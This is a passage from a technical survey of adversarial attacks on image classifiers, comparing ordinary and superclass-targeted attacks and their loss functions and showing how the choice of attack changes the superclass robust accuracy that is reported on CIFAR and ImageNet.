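| Weapons | 7 | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Felines and electronic equipment have the same number of classes, but the prediction for an attacked feline image is four times as likely to stay in its group. For mechanisms, the rate is hardly above chance. Animals and artefacts probably differ because members of an animal group look alike, whereas WordNet groups many artefacts by what they do. The pattern is similar for both attacks. With PGD, 85.7% of the errors on canines stay in the group, compared with 83.2% for the Carlini and Wagner attack.

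Ozbulak and colleagues also checked where each wrong label ranked in the network's prediction for the clean image. In 71.1% of cases it was in the top five. Since the true label ranked first, those errors fell on only four of the 999 wrong classes for each image. The classes ranked second and third accounted for 59.6% of all errors.

The study's design limits how far these figures apply to ordinary attacks. The attacker aimed at a randomly chosen class on the first network, and any wrong label on the second network counted as a success. PGD had a maximum budget of 38/255, more than nine times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. However, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), which describes how the group made the examples, reports that they saved the smallest change that fooled each of the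 other networks. An image that has only just crossed a boundary is likely to have landed in a neighbouring class, so this choice probably raises the share of similar labels. PGD succeeded in 173,549 of 799,050 possible transfers (19,025 images across 42 ordered pairs of networks), or 22%, so the sample leans towards images on which networks are easy to fool.

### Why similar classes act as targets

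Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, argue that an untargeted attack has "virtual targets", namely the classes that the network finds most similar to the true one. Their argument starts from the gradient that PGD follows. The last layer of a network turns an image into a list of features $z$ and scores each class $j$ by the product $w_j \cdot z$, where $w_j$ is a list of weights for that class. If the true class is $i$ and the network gives class $j$ the probability $p_j$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

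$$\nabla_z L = \sum_{j \neq i} p_j\,(w_j - w_i).$$

Each term moves the features away from the true class and towards one wrong class, with a strength equal to that wrong class's current probability. (Hou and colleagues give a version without the $-w_i$, but the probabilities have the same role in it.) If only one wrong class had a probability above zero, the untargeted attack would be a targeted attack towards that class.

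Suppose a network gives an image of an oak the probabilities oak 0.90, pine 0.09 and truck 0.01. The loss gradient then weights pine nine times as heavily as truck. If the first steps raise pine to 0.38 and truck only to 0.02, the ratio grows to 19, so the attack reinforces its early direction. Once the label has become "pine", the loss doesn't reward moving the prediction outside the tree superclass, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of "oak". PGD takes the sign of the gradient for each colour value, so the pixel changes don't follow these ratios exactly, but the dominant class still determines the sign for many of them.

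A second explanation is that a similar class usually has the nearest decision boundary, the set of images at which its score equals that of the true class. In the invented linear example earlier, pine could overtake oak with a budget of 0.02, while truck needed 0.05. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change therefore tends to end in a similar class. The Ozbulak group's results on ImageNet images fit this explanation. The closer the second-highest probability on the clean image was to the highest, the smaller the change that fooled another network. For PGD, the correlation was −0.64 when they measured the change in the ℓ2 norm. For attacks that use one fixed change for many images, *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports the impression that it was easier to turn a dog into another dog than perfume into a padlock, but this comparison covers only a few random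 pairs of classes.

Distance can't be the whole explanation when the budget is large enough to reach almost any class. Under ordinary PGD, 80% of the errors in Ma and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network stayed within the correct superclass, but an attack aimed at other superclasses succeeded on every image. The ordinary attack usually produced errors within the superclass even though the budget allowed errors outside it, which fits the gradient-based explanation.

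Hou and colleagues illustrate their theory with an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network under 20 steps of PGD. Almost half of the dog images were classified as cats, and over 40% of the cat images as dogs. If the attack had sent every image to a random wrong class, each of the nine would have received about 11%. In their theory, an image is similar to another class when its features point in nearly the same direction as that class's weights. This similarity can come from a shared background as well as from a shared superclass.

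Schwinn and colleagues argued that an attack that moves toward the most similar class may also miss adversarial examples elsewhere. They designed an attack that adds random noise to the network's outputs at each step, so that it tries more directions. On one defence, the noise lowered accuracy from 18.13% to 7.54%. The noise and their other changes to the loss together beat the best of three standard losses on all 19 networks, but by at most one point on 16 of them. For most of these networks, then, an attacker who only wants to make the fine label wrong loses little by moving toward similar classes.

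### Whether a plausible confusion is a success for the attacker

Ozbulak and colleagues end by asking how an adversarial success differs from a plausible misclassification. They doubt that confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign and causing an accident.

There is a good case for counting an attack as successful when it changes the label from one dog breed to another. The attacker caused the error, since all seven networks had labelled the original image correctly. A person who can tell the two breeds apart would not be fooled by a change they can barely see. Errors within a superclass can also do harm. CIFAR-100 puts "boy" and "man" together under "people", and confusing the two could let a child past an automated age check.

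The large budget in this study weakens the claim that the attacker caused the error. In the group's companion paper, random noise or a change of contrast within the same 38/255 limit changed the label of 9,615 of the 19,025 images, about half, on at least one network, so these errors could occur without an attacker. This probably matters much less at the smaller budgets usual in robustness tests.

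In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) offer a way to settle the question case by case, by stating what the attacker wants. Some attackers succeed with any wrong label, while others need a particular kind of error. In malware detection, for example, the defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. By this standard, getting a husky labeled as a malamute is a successful attack on an app that identifies breeds, but not on a filter that only has to detect dogs.

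The test also needs an attack designed to achieve the stated goal. An ordinary attack succeeds once it changes "husky" to "malamute", so the result is no evidence that the classifier would have resisted an attack aimed at "truck".

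## How to attack the superclass

A superclass attack can end in any class outside the true superclass, but plain PGD can only move away from or towards a single label. Attackers can run a separate targeted attack for each outside class, or design a loss that covers the whole superclass and run PGD once.

### One targeted attack per outside class

Ma and colleagues use a series of targeted attacks. For an image $x$ with true fine class $y$, their algorithm works as follows:

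1. List all the fine classes outside the superclass $S(y)$.
2. Take one class $\hat{y}$ from the list as the target and start from a new random point within the budget.
3. Run targeted PGD towards $\hat{y}$ for a fixed number of steps.
4. If the classifier now predicts $\hat{y}$, stop and count the attack as successful. Otherwise, cross $\hat{y}$ off the list and go back to step 2.
5. If the list is empty, count the image as robust.

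They call this a "worst-case" attack, meaning the worst case for the defender, as opposed to an attack on one randomly chosen target.

The amount of computation depends on how many classes lie outside the superclass, since each one is a target. On CIFAR-10 there are four targets for an animal and six for a vehicle. CIFAR-100-5x5 has 20 targets for every image, and the full CIFAR-100 has 95. With 20 steps per target, a CIFAR-100 image that resists every run needs 1,900 gradient computations, compared with 20 for an ordinary attack. With 200 steps per target, it needs 19,000. An ordinarily trained network takes little computation to test because the first target nearly always works, so most of the computation is spent on robust networks.

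Ma and colleagues therefore attacked only 1,000 randomly selected CIFAR-100 test images. At an accuracy of about 25%, a sample of this size has a margin of error of almost ±3 percentage points. Increasing the number of steps per run from 20 to 200 made little difference, lowering the superclass accuracy of their adversarially trained network from 24.6% to 24.0%, a drop of six images.

The success test in step 4 is too strict. Suppose the target is "bus" and the run ends with an oak classified as "streetcar". The prediction has left the tree superclass, but the algorithm treats the run as a failure because the label isn't "bus". The test also ignores every step before the last, so it misses a run that reaches "streetcar" halfway and then returns to "oak". If a later target works, the error only wastes time. If none does, the image counts as robust even though the attack found a superclass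 adversarial example. This probably affects few images, since the attack tries up to 95 targets on each one, but the error can only make the reported superclass robust accuracy too high.

The remedy is to check after every step whether the predicted label is still in $S(y)$. Kumano and colleagues do this in their experiments, stopping each attack as soon as the prediction leaves the superclass.

### Sorting the targets and stopping early

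Ma and colleagues don't specify the order of the targets, so Kumano and colleagues assume that it follows the numbering of the classes. They propose attacking the outside classes in descending order of their scores on the clean image, since a smaller change in scores is enough to make a high-scoring class the prediction. AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD chooses its nine targets by the same rule, but from all the wrong classes, so some of the targets for an oak could be other trees.

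A full search in sorted order tries the same targets as before, so it is just as strong, apart from variation from the random starts. To save more time, the attacker can stop after the first $k$ targets.

Kumano and colleagues measured the effect on adversarially trained networks, using one A100 GPU, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps per run. Their ImageNet test used 5,000 images and the taxonomy with 558 superclasses, which leaves nearly 1,000 targets per image. All targeted attacks in the table use cross-entropy. The last row shows their best single-run attack, explained below.

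| Superclass attack | CIFAR-100 superclass accuracy | Minutes | ImageNet superclass accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All targets, in class order | 25.4% | 170 | 20.6% | 2,030 |
| All targets, sorted | 25.4% | 138 | 20.6% | 1,530 |
| First 5 targets | 25.7% | 7 | 21.9% | 9 |
| First 3 targets | 26.1% | 4 | 22.5% | 6 |
| First target only | 28.2% | 1 | 27.5% | 2 |
| One run against the whole superclass | 26.3% | 1 | 21.7% | 2 |

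Sorting alone saves only 19% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 25% on ImageNet, because the attack has to try every target on a robust image, whatever the order. About a quarter of the CIFAR-100 images are robust to all 95 targets. Each additional target takes about a minute and a half, so the last 90 take 131 of the 138 minutes but lower superclass accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points.

Most successes come from the first target. The CIFAR-100 network has 76.5% superclass accuracy on clean images, and the full search lowers this by 51.1 points. The first target alone accounts for 48.3 of those points, or 95%. On ImageNet the share is 84%, so a longer list of targets is more useful there.

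Kumano and colleagues advise against making a large $k$ the standard for robustness tests, because few research groups could manage the computation. At the speed they measured, a full sorted search on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than ten days. This is a good reason to use a small $k$ when comparing many networks, but on ImageNet, stopping after five targets leaves the upper bound on robustness 1.3 points higher than the full search. For a single CIFAR-100 network, a full search takes a little over two hours, which seems practical for a final result.

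The loss for each target also matters. On ImageNet, replacing cross-entropy with the difference between the target's score and the highest other score lowers superclass accuracy after five targets from 21.9% to 21.2% and takes slightly less time. On CIFAR-100, the same change raises accuracy from 25.7% to 25.9%. Kumano and colleagues ran the full search only with cross-entropy, so a full ImageNet search with score differences might lower accuracy below 20.6%.

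*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing targets by meaning instead, with a language model measuring how similar two class names are. According to the paper, a network's scores can depend on incidental details of the image, such as another object in the background. The paper also describes WordNet as awkward for this purpose, because someone has to match each class to a WordNet entry by hand and many distant classes end up with the same similarity. A superclass attack could order its targets by the language model's similarity scores, and the order would be the same for every image of an oak. That would make tests easier to interpret, but it might weaken the attack, because if a road in the background raises the score for "bus", "bus" is probably an easier target for that image.

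### One run against the whole superclass

A single run needs a loss that grows as the prediction moves out of the superclass. Kumano and colleagues tested 15 such losses, many of them based on the loss of Carlini and Wagner. For an ordinary attack this is

$$\max_{j\neq y} g_j - g_y,$$

where $g_j$ is the score for class $j$. It is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the true one. For a superclass attack, let $S$ be the true superclass and $j^*$ the outside class with the highest score at the current step. The three basic versions are

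$$L_{\max} = g_{j^*} - \max_{i\in S} g_i,$$

$$L_{\text{sum}} = g_{j^*} - \sum_{i\in S} g_i,$$

$$L_{\text{LSE}} = g_{j^*} - \log\sum_{i\in S} e^{g_i}.$$

(LSE stands for log-sum-exp.) All three raise only one outside class, because one winner is enough and raising several would divide the effort.

The losses differ in how they push down the scores of the classes inside the superclass. Suppose the superclass has three trees, with scores of 5 for oak, 4 for pine and 0 for maple. The max loss pushes down only oak. The sum loss pushes all three down equally, even though maple's score is already far below the others. The log-sum-exp loss weights each tree by its share of $\sum e^{g_i}$, where $g_i$ is the score of tree $i$, so oak gets 73% of the push, pine 27% and maple 0.5%.

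The max loss matches the goal exactly, since it is positive only when the prediction is outside the superclass, but according to Kumano and colleagues, it can oscillate. A step that lowers the score for oak may raise the score for pine, which then becomes the highest-scoring tree. The next step lowers the score for pine and may let the score for oak rise again. Losses that lower the scores for all the trees at every step should avoid this.

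Kumano and colleagues' best loss over 100 steps is a sum in which each score is multiplied by the class's probability $p_i$:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = p_{j^*}\,g_{j^*} - \sum_{i\in S} p_i\,g_i.$$

This keeps the attack from pushing the classifier toward trees like maple. The table shows superclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 after attacks with different losses. Without an attack, accuracy is 76.5% for the adversarially trained network and 87.5% for the normally trained one.

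| Loss | Adversarially trained, 1 step | Adversarially trained, 10 steps | Adversarially trained, 100 steps | Ordinarily trained, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 51.8% | 33.5% | 28.2% | 0.00% |
| Sum | 57.4% | 40.9% | 35.4% | 0.00% |
| Weighted sum | 55.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 0.00% |
| Log-sum-exp | 51.2% | 33.1% | 27.8% | 0.00% |
| Cross-entropy of summed probabilities | 52.6% | 33.1% | 27.1% | 6.61% |
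| Cross-entropy of summed scores | 62.4% | 52.3% | 49.6% | 38.7% |
| Sum of cross-entropies | 73.2% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 77.2% |

Oscillation seems to explain only a small part of the differences. The log-sum-exp loss pushes on every tree at each step, yet after 100 steps it is only 0.4 points better than the max loss on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points worse on ImageNet. The weighted sum beats the max loss by more, 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, most of that gain comes from the weighting, since a max loss with the same weights leaves 21.9% superclass accuracy, compared with 21.7% for the weighted sum. This makes sense because many ImageNet superclasses contain only one class.

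The best loss also depends on the number of steps. Log-sum-exp is the strongest after one step, 4.2 points ahead of the weighted sum, but the weighted sum is ahead after 100 steps. A loss that works well for evaluation may therefore be a poor choice for a very short attack during training.

### Why cross-entropy is hard to extend to a group

The obvious way to adapt an ordinary attack is to add up the cross-entropies of all the classes in the superclass and raise the total:

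$$L = -\sum_{i\in S}\log p_i.$$

This barely works, leaving the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with 72.1% superclass accuracy, 4.4 points below its clean accuracy. Kumano and colleagues explain that the terms conflict, because raising the cross-entropy for one class lowers its probability and raises those of the other classes, including the other trees.

The derivative of the loss shows how bad the conflict is. If the superclass has $n$ classes, the derivative with respect to the score of class $m$ is

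$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_m} = n\,p_m - \mathbf{1}[m\in S].$$

For a class inside the superclass, this derivative is positive when the class's probability is above $1/n$, so the attack raises that class's score. Suppose an image of an oak has probabilities of 0.90 for oak, 0.02 for each of the other four trees and 0.02 for truck. The derivative is $5\times 0.90 - 1 = 3.5$ for oak, −0.9 for each of the other trees and 0.1 for truck. The attack therefore pushes up oak's score 35 times as strongly as truck's. It can increase the loss without limit by making the classifier more certain of "oak", because the cross-entropies of the other four trees keep growing.

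Replacing the sum with log-sum-exp makes this slightly worse, leaving superclass accuracy at 74.5% after 100 steps. The loss then equals $\log\sum_{i\in S} 1/p_i$, which is dominated by the least likely tree.

Another option is to add up the scores in each superclass first, turn these totals into probabilities and take the cross-entropy of the true superclass:

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{i\in S} g_i\right)}{\sum_{I}\exp\left(\sum_{i\in I} g_i\right)},$$

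where $I$ runs over all the superclasses. The trouble here is vanishing gradients. If the five trees have scores of 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, their total is 17. A group of vehicles with scores of 3, 1, 0, 0 and −1 has a total of 3. The best tree is only 2 points ahead of the best vehicle, but the totals differ by 14, so the formula gives the vehicles less than a millionth of the trees' probability. With the true superclass so close to a probability of 1, the gradient is close to zero. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network this loss leaves 49.6% superclass accuracy, which is worse than the 43.1% that Kumano and colleagues get from an ordinary attack.

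The remaining version takes the cross-entropy of the summed probabilities, $-\log\sum_{i\in S} p_i$. It has no internal conflict, because the loss falls when any tree becomes more likely. But its gradient also vanishes when the network is nearly certain of the superclass, which is consistent with its failure to move 6.61% of images on the ordinarily trained network. On the adversarially trained network, it fails on 27.1% of images, fewer than the max and log-sum-exp losses. Kumano and colleagues conclude that single-run superclass attacks shouldn't use cross-entropy. That seems too broad, because this version works well on the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network.

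### Searching for the smallest change

All the attacks so far fix the budget and ask whether the prediction can leave the superclass. The attacker can also look for the smallest change that achieves this:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{j\notin S}\,\min_{l\in S}\,\big[g_j(x+\delta) - g_l(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

The constraint is a minimax condition. The attacker chooses the outside class $j$ that gives the best result, and $l$ is the inside class that is hardest for $j$ to beat. The left side of the constraint equals $L_{\max}$.

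For a neural network this problem is too hard to solve exactly, but two simplifications make it manageable. The first is to fix one target $j$ at a time. The second is to approximate each score near $x$ by a straight line, $g(x+\delta)\approx g(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla g(x)$. The constraint then becomes one linear inequality for each class in the superclass:

$$\delta\cdot\big(\nabla g_j(x)-\nabla g_l(x)\big) \ge g_l(x)-g_j(x)+c \quad\text{for every } l\in S.$$

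The constant $c>0$ pushes the image slightly past the boundary. In the invented example with oak, pine and truck, an attack aimed at truck must satisfy two inequalities, one for each tree. A standard solver can quickly find the smallest change that satisfies both. The attacker solves the problem for each outside class and keeps the smallest change that also works on the real network.

Putting the inequalities for several outside classes into one problem to save time would be a mistake. The solution would then have to make all of those classes score higher than every tree class, although one is enough, so the change could only stay the same or get larger.

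Ranking the targets by score also works well here. In a test on 1,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing, the highest-scoring outside class needed the smallest change for 788 images (79%). For another 176, the best target was on a short list of the next-ranked classes. The right target is easier to guess here than on CIFAR-100 because there are so few classes, and three of the five superclasses in this test contained only one class. The 79% is lower than the 95% calculated above for CIFAR-100, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first target can succeed within the budget even if another target would have needed a smaller change.

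### Classifiers that predict the superclass separately

Some classifiers have a component that predicts the superclass directly. An attacker can then use the superclass as the label in an otherwise normal attack and doesn't need a list of fine classes.

Ma and colleagues tried this on a classifier they built from one network that predicts the superclass and a separate network for each superclass that predicts the fine class within it. The classifier multiplies the superclass probability by the fine-class probability and chooses the fine class with the highest product. They attacked only the superclass network, using 20 steps of PGD towards each wrong superclass, so a CIFAR-100 image needed at most 19 runs instead of 95.

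| Training method | Attack on the superclass network, 20 steps | Attack on the whole classifier, 20 steps | Attack on the whole classifier, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 4.00% | 3.30% |
| Adversarial training | 29.96% | 25.80% | 24.40% |
| TRADES | 29.38% | 29.20% | 28.90% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that attacking the superclass network alone is weaker than attacking the whole classifier. This is clearly true only for adversarial training. For TRADES, the difference at 20 steps is far too small to matter with 1,000 test images, and for ordinary training the attack on the superclass network is stronger. Part of the reason could be that the attack on the whole classifier counted as a success only if it produced one exact fine label.

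Fooling the superclass network isn't always enough, because the final label depends on both the superclass probability and the probability of the class within it. Suppose an attack on an oak lowers the probability of "trees" to 0.40 and raises "vehicles" to 0.60. If the tree network still gives oak 0.90 and the vehicle network divides its probability evenly among five vehicles, the product is 0.36 for oak and 0.12 for each vehicle, so the classifier still predicts "oak".

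In other systems, the superclass prediction comes first and is final. Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, attack a classifier that first assigns an image to one of eight categories, such as "bird" or "vehicle", and then passes it to a separate network for that category. It covers 393 ImageNet classes. Their attack uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, for or against. Let $R_a$ be the map of these contributions for the original category and $R_b$ the map for the category with the second-highest probability. The attack lowers

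$$\|R_a^+\|_1 - \|R_b^+\|_1 - \|R_a^-\|_1 + \|R_b^-\|_1,$$

where + and − mark the evidence for and against a category. It therefore weakens the case for the original category and strengthens the case for its nearest rival, and it chooses the rival again at every step.

In one example, the attack shifts the network's attention from a car to the person sitting in it, and the prediction changes from "vehicle" to "clothes". Such examples help explain why an attack works, which is the method's stated purpose. The method is a weaker test of robustness than existing attacks. It changed the category of 87.1% of 1,000 images when each colour value could change by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, and 99.3% when the limit was 40. PGD aimed at the category succeeded on every image, and at the limit of 10 its largest change to any colour value was on average about a quarter of the new attack's. The network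 had no defence, so a 100% success rate is not surprising.

Dong and colleagues attack CLIP's superclass predictions by running AutoAttack with the descriptions of the superclasses one level up instead of the fine-class descriptions, using a perturbation budget of 1/255. One such attack takes about as long as an ordinary one. Training on several levels of a taxonomy takes much longer if each level has its own attack, but only slightly longer if the levels share one perturbation. In their training runs, a pass through the data took 70.1 minutes when they attacked only the fine classes, 154.2 minutes with a separate attack at each level, and 73.2 minutes with a single attack on a weighted sum of the losses at all levels.

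### Superclass attacks on generated images

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar success test for attacks that don't start from a photograph. The attack gives a class name to a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, and steers this process so that a classifier mislabels the result. At each stage, it roughly predicts the finished image and adjusts the current one to make a wrong label more likely. It also limits how much the image can differ from the one the model would have produced without an attack.

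A generated image has no true label apart from its prompt. If someone asks for a husky and the classifier labels the image "malamute", the generator may have drawn a dog that looks like a malamute. Hu and colleagues therefore use a taxonomy to decide which labels are different enough from the prompt to count as errors. This makes their attack success rates more meaningful, but the rates aren't comparable with superclass robust accuracy on real test images.

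## How the choice of attack changes the reported superclass robustness

A superclass score depends on which errors the evaluator counts and on which attack produces the images. Counting every wrong label as a failure understates how often the superclass survives, because some wrong labels are still in the true superclass. Reusing the images from an ordinary attack and checking whether each predicted label is in the true superclass takes little extra computation, but it overstates how often the superclass survives. An ordinary attack's objective does not reward leaving the superclass, so the attack often ends at a similar class even when the perturbation budget would have allowed a label outside the superclass. Similarly, an attack success rate that includes every oak labelled "pine" exaggerates the danger to a system that only needs to recognise trees.

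### One hundred images

Take the CIFAR-100 network that Ma and colleagues trained adversarially. They attacked it with 200 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, once in the ordinary way and once with a targeted run for each outside class. Out of every 100 test images, the network got this many right:

| | Fine class | Superclass |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59 | 70 |
| Ordinary attack | 21 | 37 |
| Superclass attack | not reported | 24 |

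(With 20 steps, the three figures under attack are 21, 38 and 25.)

The ordinary attack leaves 79 images with the wrong fine label, but 16 of these are still classified in the right superclass. The other 63 are superclass errors, and 30 of those existed before the attack. An attacker who claims 79 successes has therefore caused only 33 new superclass errors.

The superclass attack produces 76 superclass errors, so about 13 images that seemed safe under the ordinary attack were not. Superclass attacks can cause at least 46 superclass errors beyond those the classifier makes without an attack, and the ordinary attack causes only 33 of them.

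The superclass attack removes most of the apparent benefit of scoring by superclass. Under the ordinary attack, 16 images lose their fine label but keep their superclass. Under the superclass attack, the difference between the two scores shrinks to 3, and even that is uncertain because the sample for this attack is small. On this network, an attacker who can change the fine label can apparently change the superclass nearly as often.

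### Why 21 is not a lower bound

It is tempting to conclude that the true superclass robust accuracy lies between 21% and 24%. True fine robust accuracy $R$ can't exceed true superclass robust accuracy $R^S$, after all. But 21% is only what one attack left, so it is an upper bound on $R$. What the measurements support (ignoring sampling error) is

$$R \le 21\%, \qquad R \le R^S \le 24\%.$$

Neither statement rules out an $R^S$ below 21%. If the true values were 15% for the fine class and 18% for the superclass, imperfect attacks could still give measured values of 21% and 24%. The measured values can even be in the wrong order, as with the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, whose measured fine accuracy was higher than its measured superclass accuracy.

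There is a simple way to avoid such contradictions. An image that a superclass attack turns into a "truck" is also a fine-label error, so the evaluator should count it in both scores. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks, the pooled scores are

$$R_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i \text{ for every } A\in\mathcal{A}\big],$$

$$R^S_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) \in S(y_i) \text{ for every } A\in\mathcal{A}\big].$$

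Any image that counts towards $R_{\mathcal{A}}$ also counts towards $R^S_{\mathcal{A}}$, so $R_{\mathcal{A}} \le R^S_{\mathcal{A}}$. AutoAttack already pools its four attacks this way for fine labels. Both pooled scores are still upper bounds on the true robustness.

### The gap on different datasets

Ma and colleagues ran the same comparison on three versions of CIFAR, with a budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | Training | Fine accuracy, ordinary attack | Superclass accuracy, ordinary attack | Superclass accuracy, superclass attack |
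|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.00% | 79.73% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 47.65% | 87.40% | 72.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.89% | 88.15% | 79.76% |
| CIFAR-100-5x5 | Ordinary | 0.00% | 65.52% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100-5x5 | Adversarial | 24.12% | 70.68% | 42.20% |
| CIFAR-100-5x5 | TRADES | 28.36% | 69.60% | 48.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.01% | 24.89% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 21.36% | 37.80% | 24.60% |
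| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 26.69% | 41.47% | 30.00% |

The superclass attack reduces the superclass score of ordinarily trained networks to zero on all three datasets, so their superclass score under an ordinary attack is not a useful measure of robustness.

Testing defended networks with the ordinary attack overstates their superclass accuracy by 8 to 28 points. The gap is largest on the 25-class dataset. Its superclasses are very distinct and the ordinary attack usually leaves the prediction in the correct one, but the networks are still weak enough for a superclass attack to move it to another. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack leaves the prediction in the correct superclass even more often, but the gap is smaller because more images also keep their correct superclass under a superclass attack.

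In the table, superclass accuracy under the superclass attack exceeds fine accuracy under the ordinary attack by 24 to 31 points on CIFAR-10, 18 to 20 points on the 25-class dataset, and only about 3 points on the full CIFAR-100. The difference is smallest on CIFAR-100 probably because an attacker can choose from 95 classes outside the true superclass, some of which look much like the true class. Counting every error therefore understates superclass robustness much more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

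The same paper's figures for untargeted attacks at 4/255 are not safe to reuse. In its table of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-100, the 4/255 and 8/255 columns are identical except for a single digit in one entry, and halving the budget can't have had so little effect. At 4/255, the paper's superclass attack leaves the adversarially trained network with 43.30%, while the ordinary attack supposedly leaves 37.80%, which would make the ordinary attack stronger. The 8/255 column seems to be correct, because it fits well with the results for 50, 100 and 200 steps at that budget.

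### A second comparison, with two ordinary attacks

Kumano and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger CIFAR-100 networks and on ImageNet. They tried several losses for the ordinary attack, including cross-entropy and the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the true-class score. The last column shows the results of their full search over all outside classes.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Ordinary attack, cross-entropy | Ordinary attack, score difference | Superclass attack |
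|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 87.5% | 30.1% | 34.7% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 76.5% | 43.1% | 47.6% | 25.4% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 81.7% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 64.2% | 26.1% | 32.8% | 20.6% |

With cross-entropy, the ordinary attack overstates the superclass accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by 17.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.5 points on ImageNet. Kumano and colleagues attribute the smaller ImageNet gap to its small superclasses, which average 1.79 classes each.

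The overstatement grows to 22.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 12.2 on ImageNet when the attack's loss uses score differences instead of cross-entropy. One likely reason is that the score-difference loss raises only the strongest wrong class, which is often in the same superclass, while cross-entropy raises all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. Two evaluators using different losses could therefore both report "superclass accuracy under an untargeted attack" for the same ImageNet network and differ by almost 7 points.

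These gaps may be underestimates. Kumano and colleagues let the ordinary attack continue after the fine label was wrong and stopped it only when the prediction left the superclass. An attack that stops at the first wrong fine label, which is enough for a fine-label test, would leave more images in their superclass. Superclass accuracy computed from adversarial images saved for such a test is therefore likely to be overstated by more.

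Although ordinary attacks are a poor test of superclass robustness, they can still greatly reduce superclass accuracy. Kumano and colleagues write that these attacks "cannot cause superclass misclassification" when the superclasses follow visual similarity, but their own results contradict this. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, the ordinary attack lowers superclass accuracy by 33.4 points, about two thirds of the drop caused by the full superclass search. On ImageNet, it causes 87% of the full search's drop.

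The result is similar on Fashion-MNIST, the set of clothing pictures, for a network without a defence. An ordinary attack left nearly half of the 10,000 test images in their true superclass, while an attack designed to leave the superclass failed on only 194. This comparison is less well controlled than the others because the two attacks didn't share a budget. The superclass attack made the pictures less similar to the originals, so some of its advantage may come from larger changes.

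### Weak superclass attacks

Even an attack aimed at the superclass measures superclass robustness poorly if it is weak. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* tested five targeted attacks on three normally trained ImageNet networks. Each attack targeted the class most or least similar to the true class, according to WordNet or one of three language or image-language models.

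PGD reached the least similar class in 99% to 100% of cases, whichever network it attacked and whichever source supplied the target. This agrees with the drop to zero in both tables above, since PGD can push an undefended network's prediction even to a very distant class.

The results were very different for a one-step gradient attack, which reached the target class in 4% to 27% of cases when the target was the most similar class and in at most 4% when it was the least similar. With either target, it still changed the label of roughly nine images in ten, though usually not to the target class. An evaluator who used this attack with a dissimilar target and counted only exact hits would conclude that the networks almost never make serious mistakes, when in fact one step is too few to move the prediction that far.

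Testing only one target class can also overstate robustness. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) measured how often PGD made networks misclassify images from each CIFAR-10 class as each of the other classes. On adversarially trained networks, the success rates for making vehicles look like animals to the network could fall to almost zero. The paper concludes that adversarial training helps a network separate the superclasses.

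Success rates for pairs of classes are weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. Under an ordinary attack, a low rate from "truck" to "cat" may only mean that the attack ended at "automobile" instead. Under a targeted attack, a low rate shows resistance to one target, but an attacker who wants any animal label can try six. In the CIFAR-10 test by Ma and colleagues, the superclass attack lowered the adversarially trained network's superclass accuracy by 25.5 points from its clean value. Each image has an average of 4.8 classes outside its superclass, so even a success rate of about 5% per target could produce a drop that large if each target worked on different images.

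### Rankings that reverse

The ordinary attack overstates superclass accuracy by different amounts for different networks, so it can rank them incorrectly. The clearest cases come from training methods designed to protect the superclass.

In one of these, Ma and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network on targeted examples, using PGD to push the prediction for each training image towards a random class outside the true superclass. Under the ordinary attack, this network had 41.30% superclass accuracy, compared with 37.80% for standard adversarial training. Under the superclass attack, it had 22.10%, compared with 24.60% for standard adversarial training.

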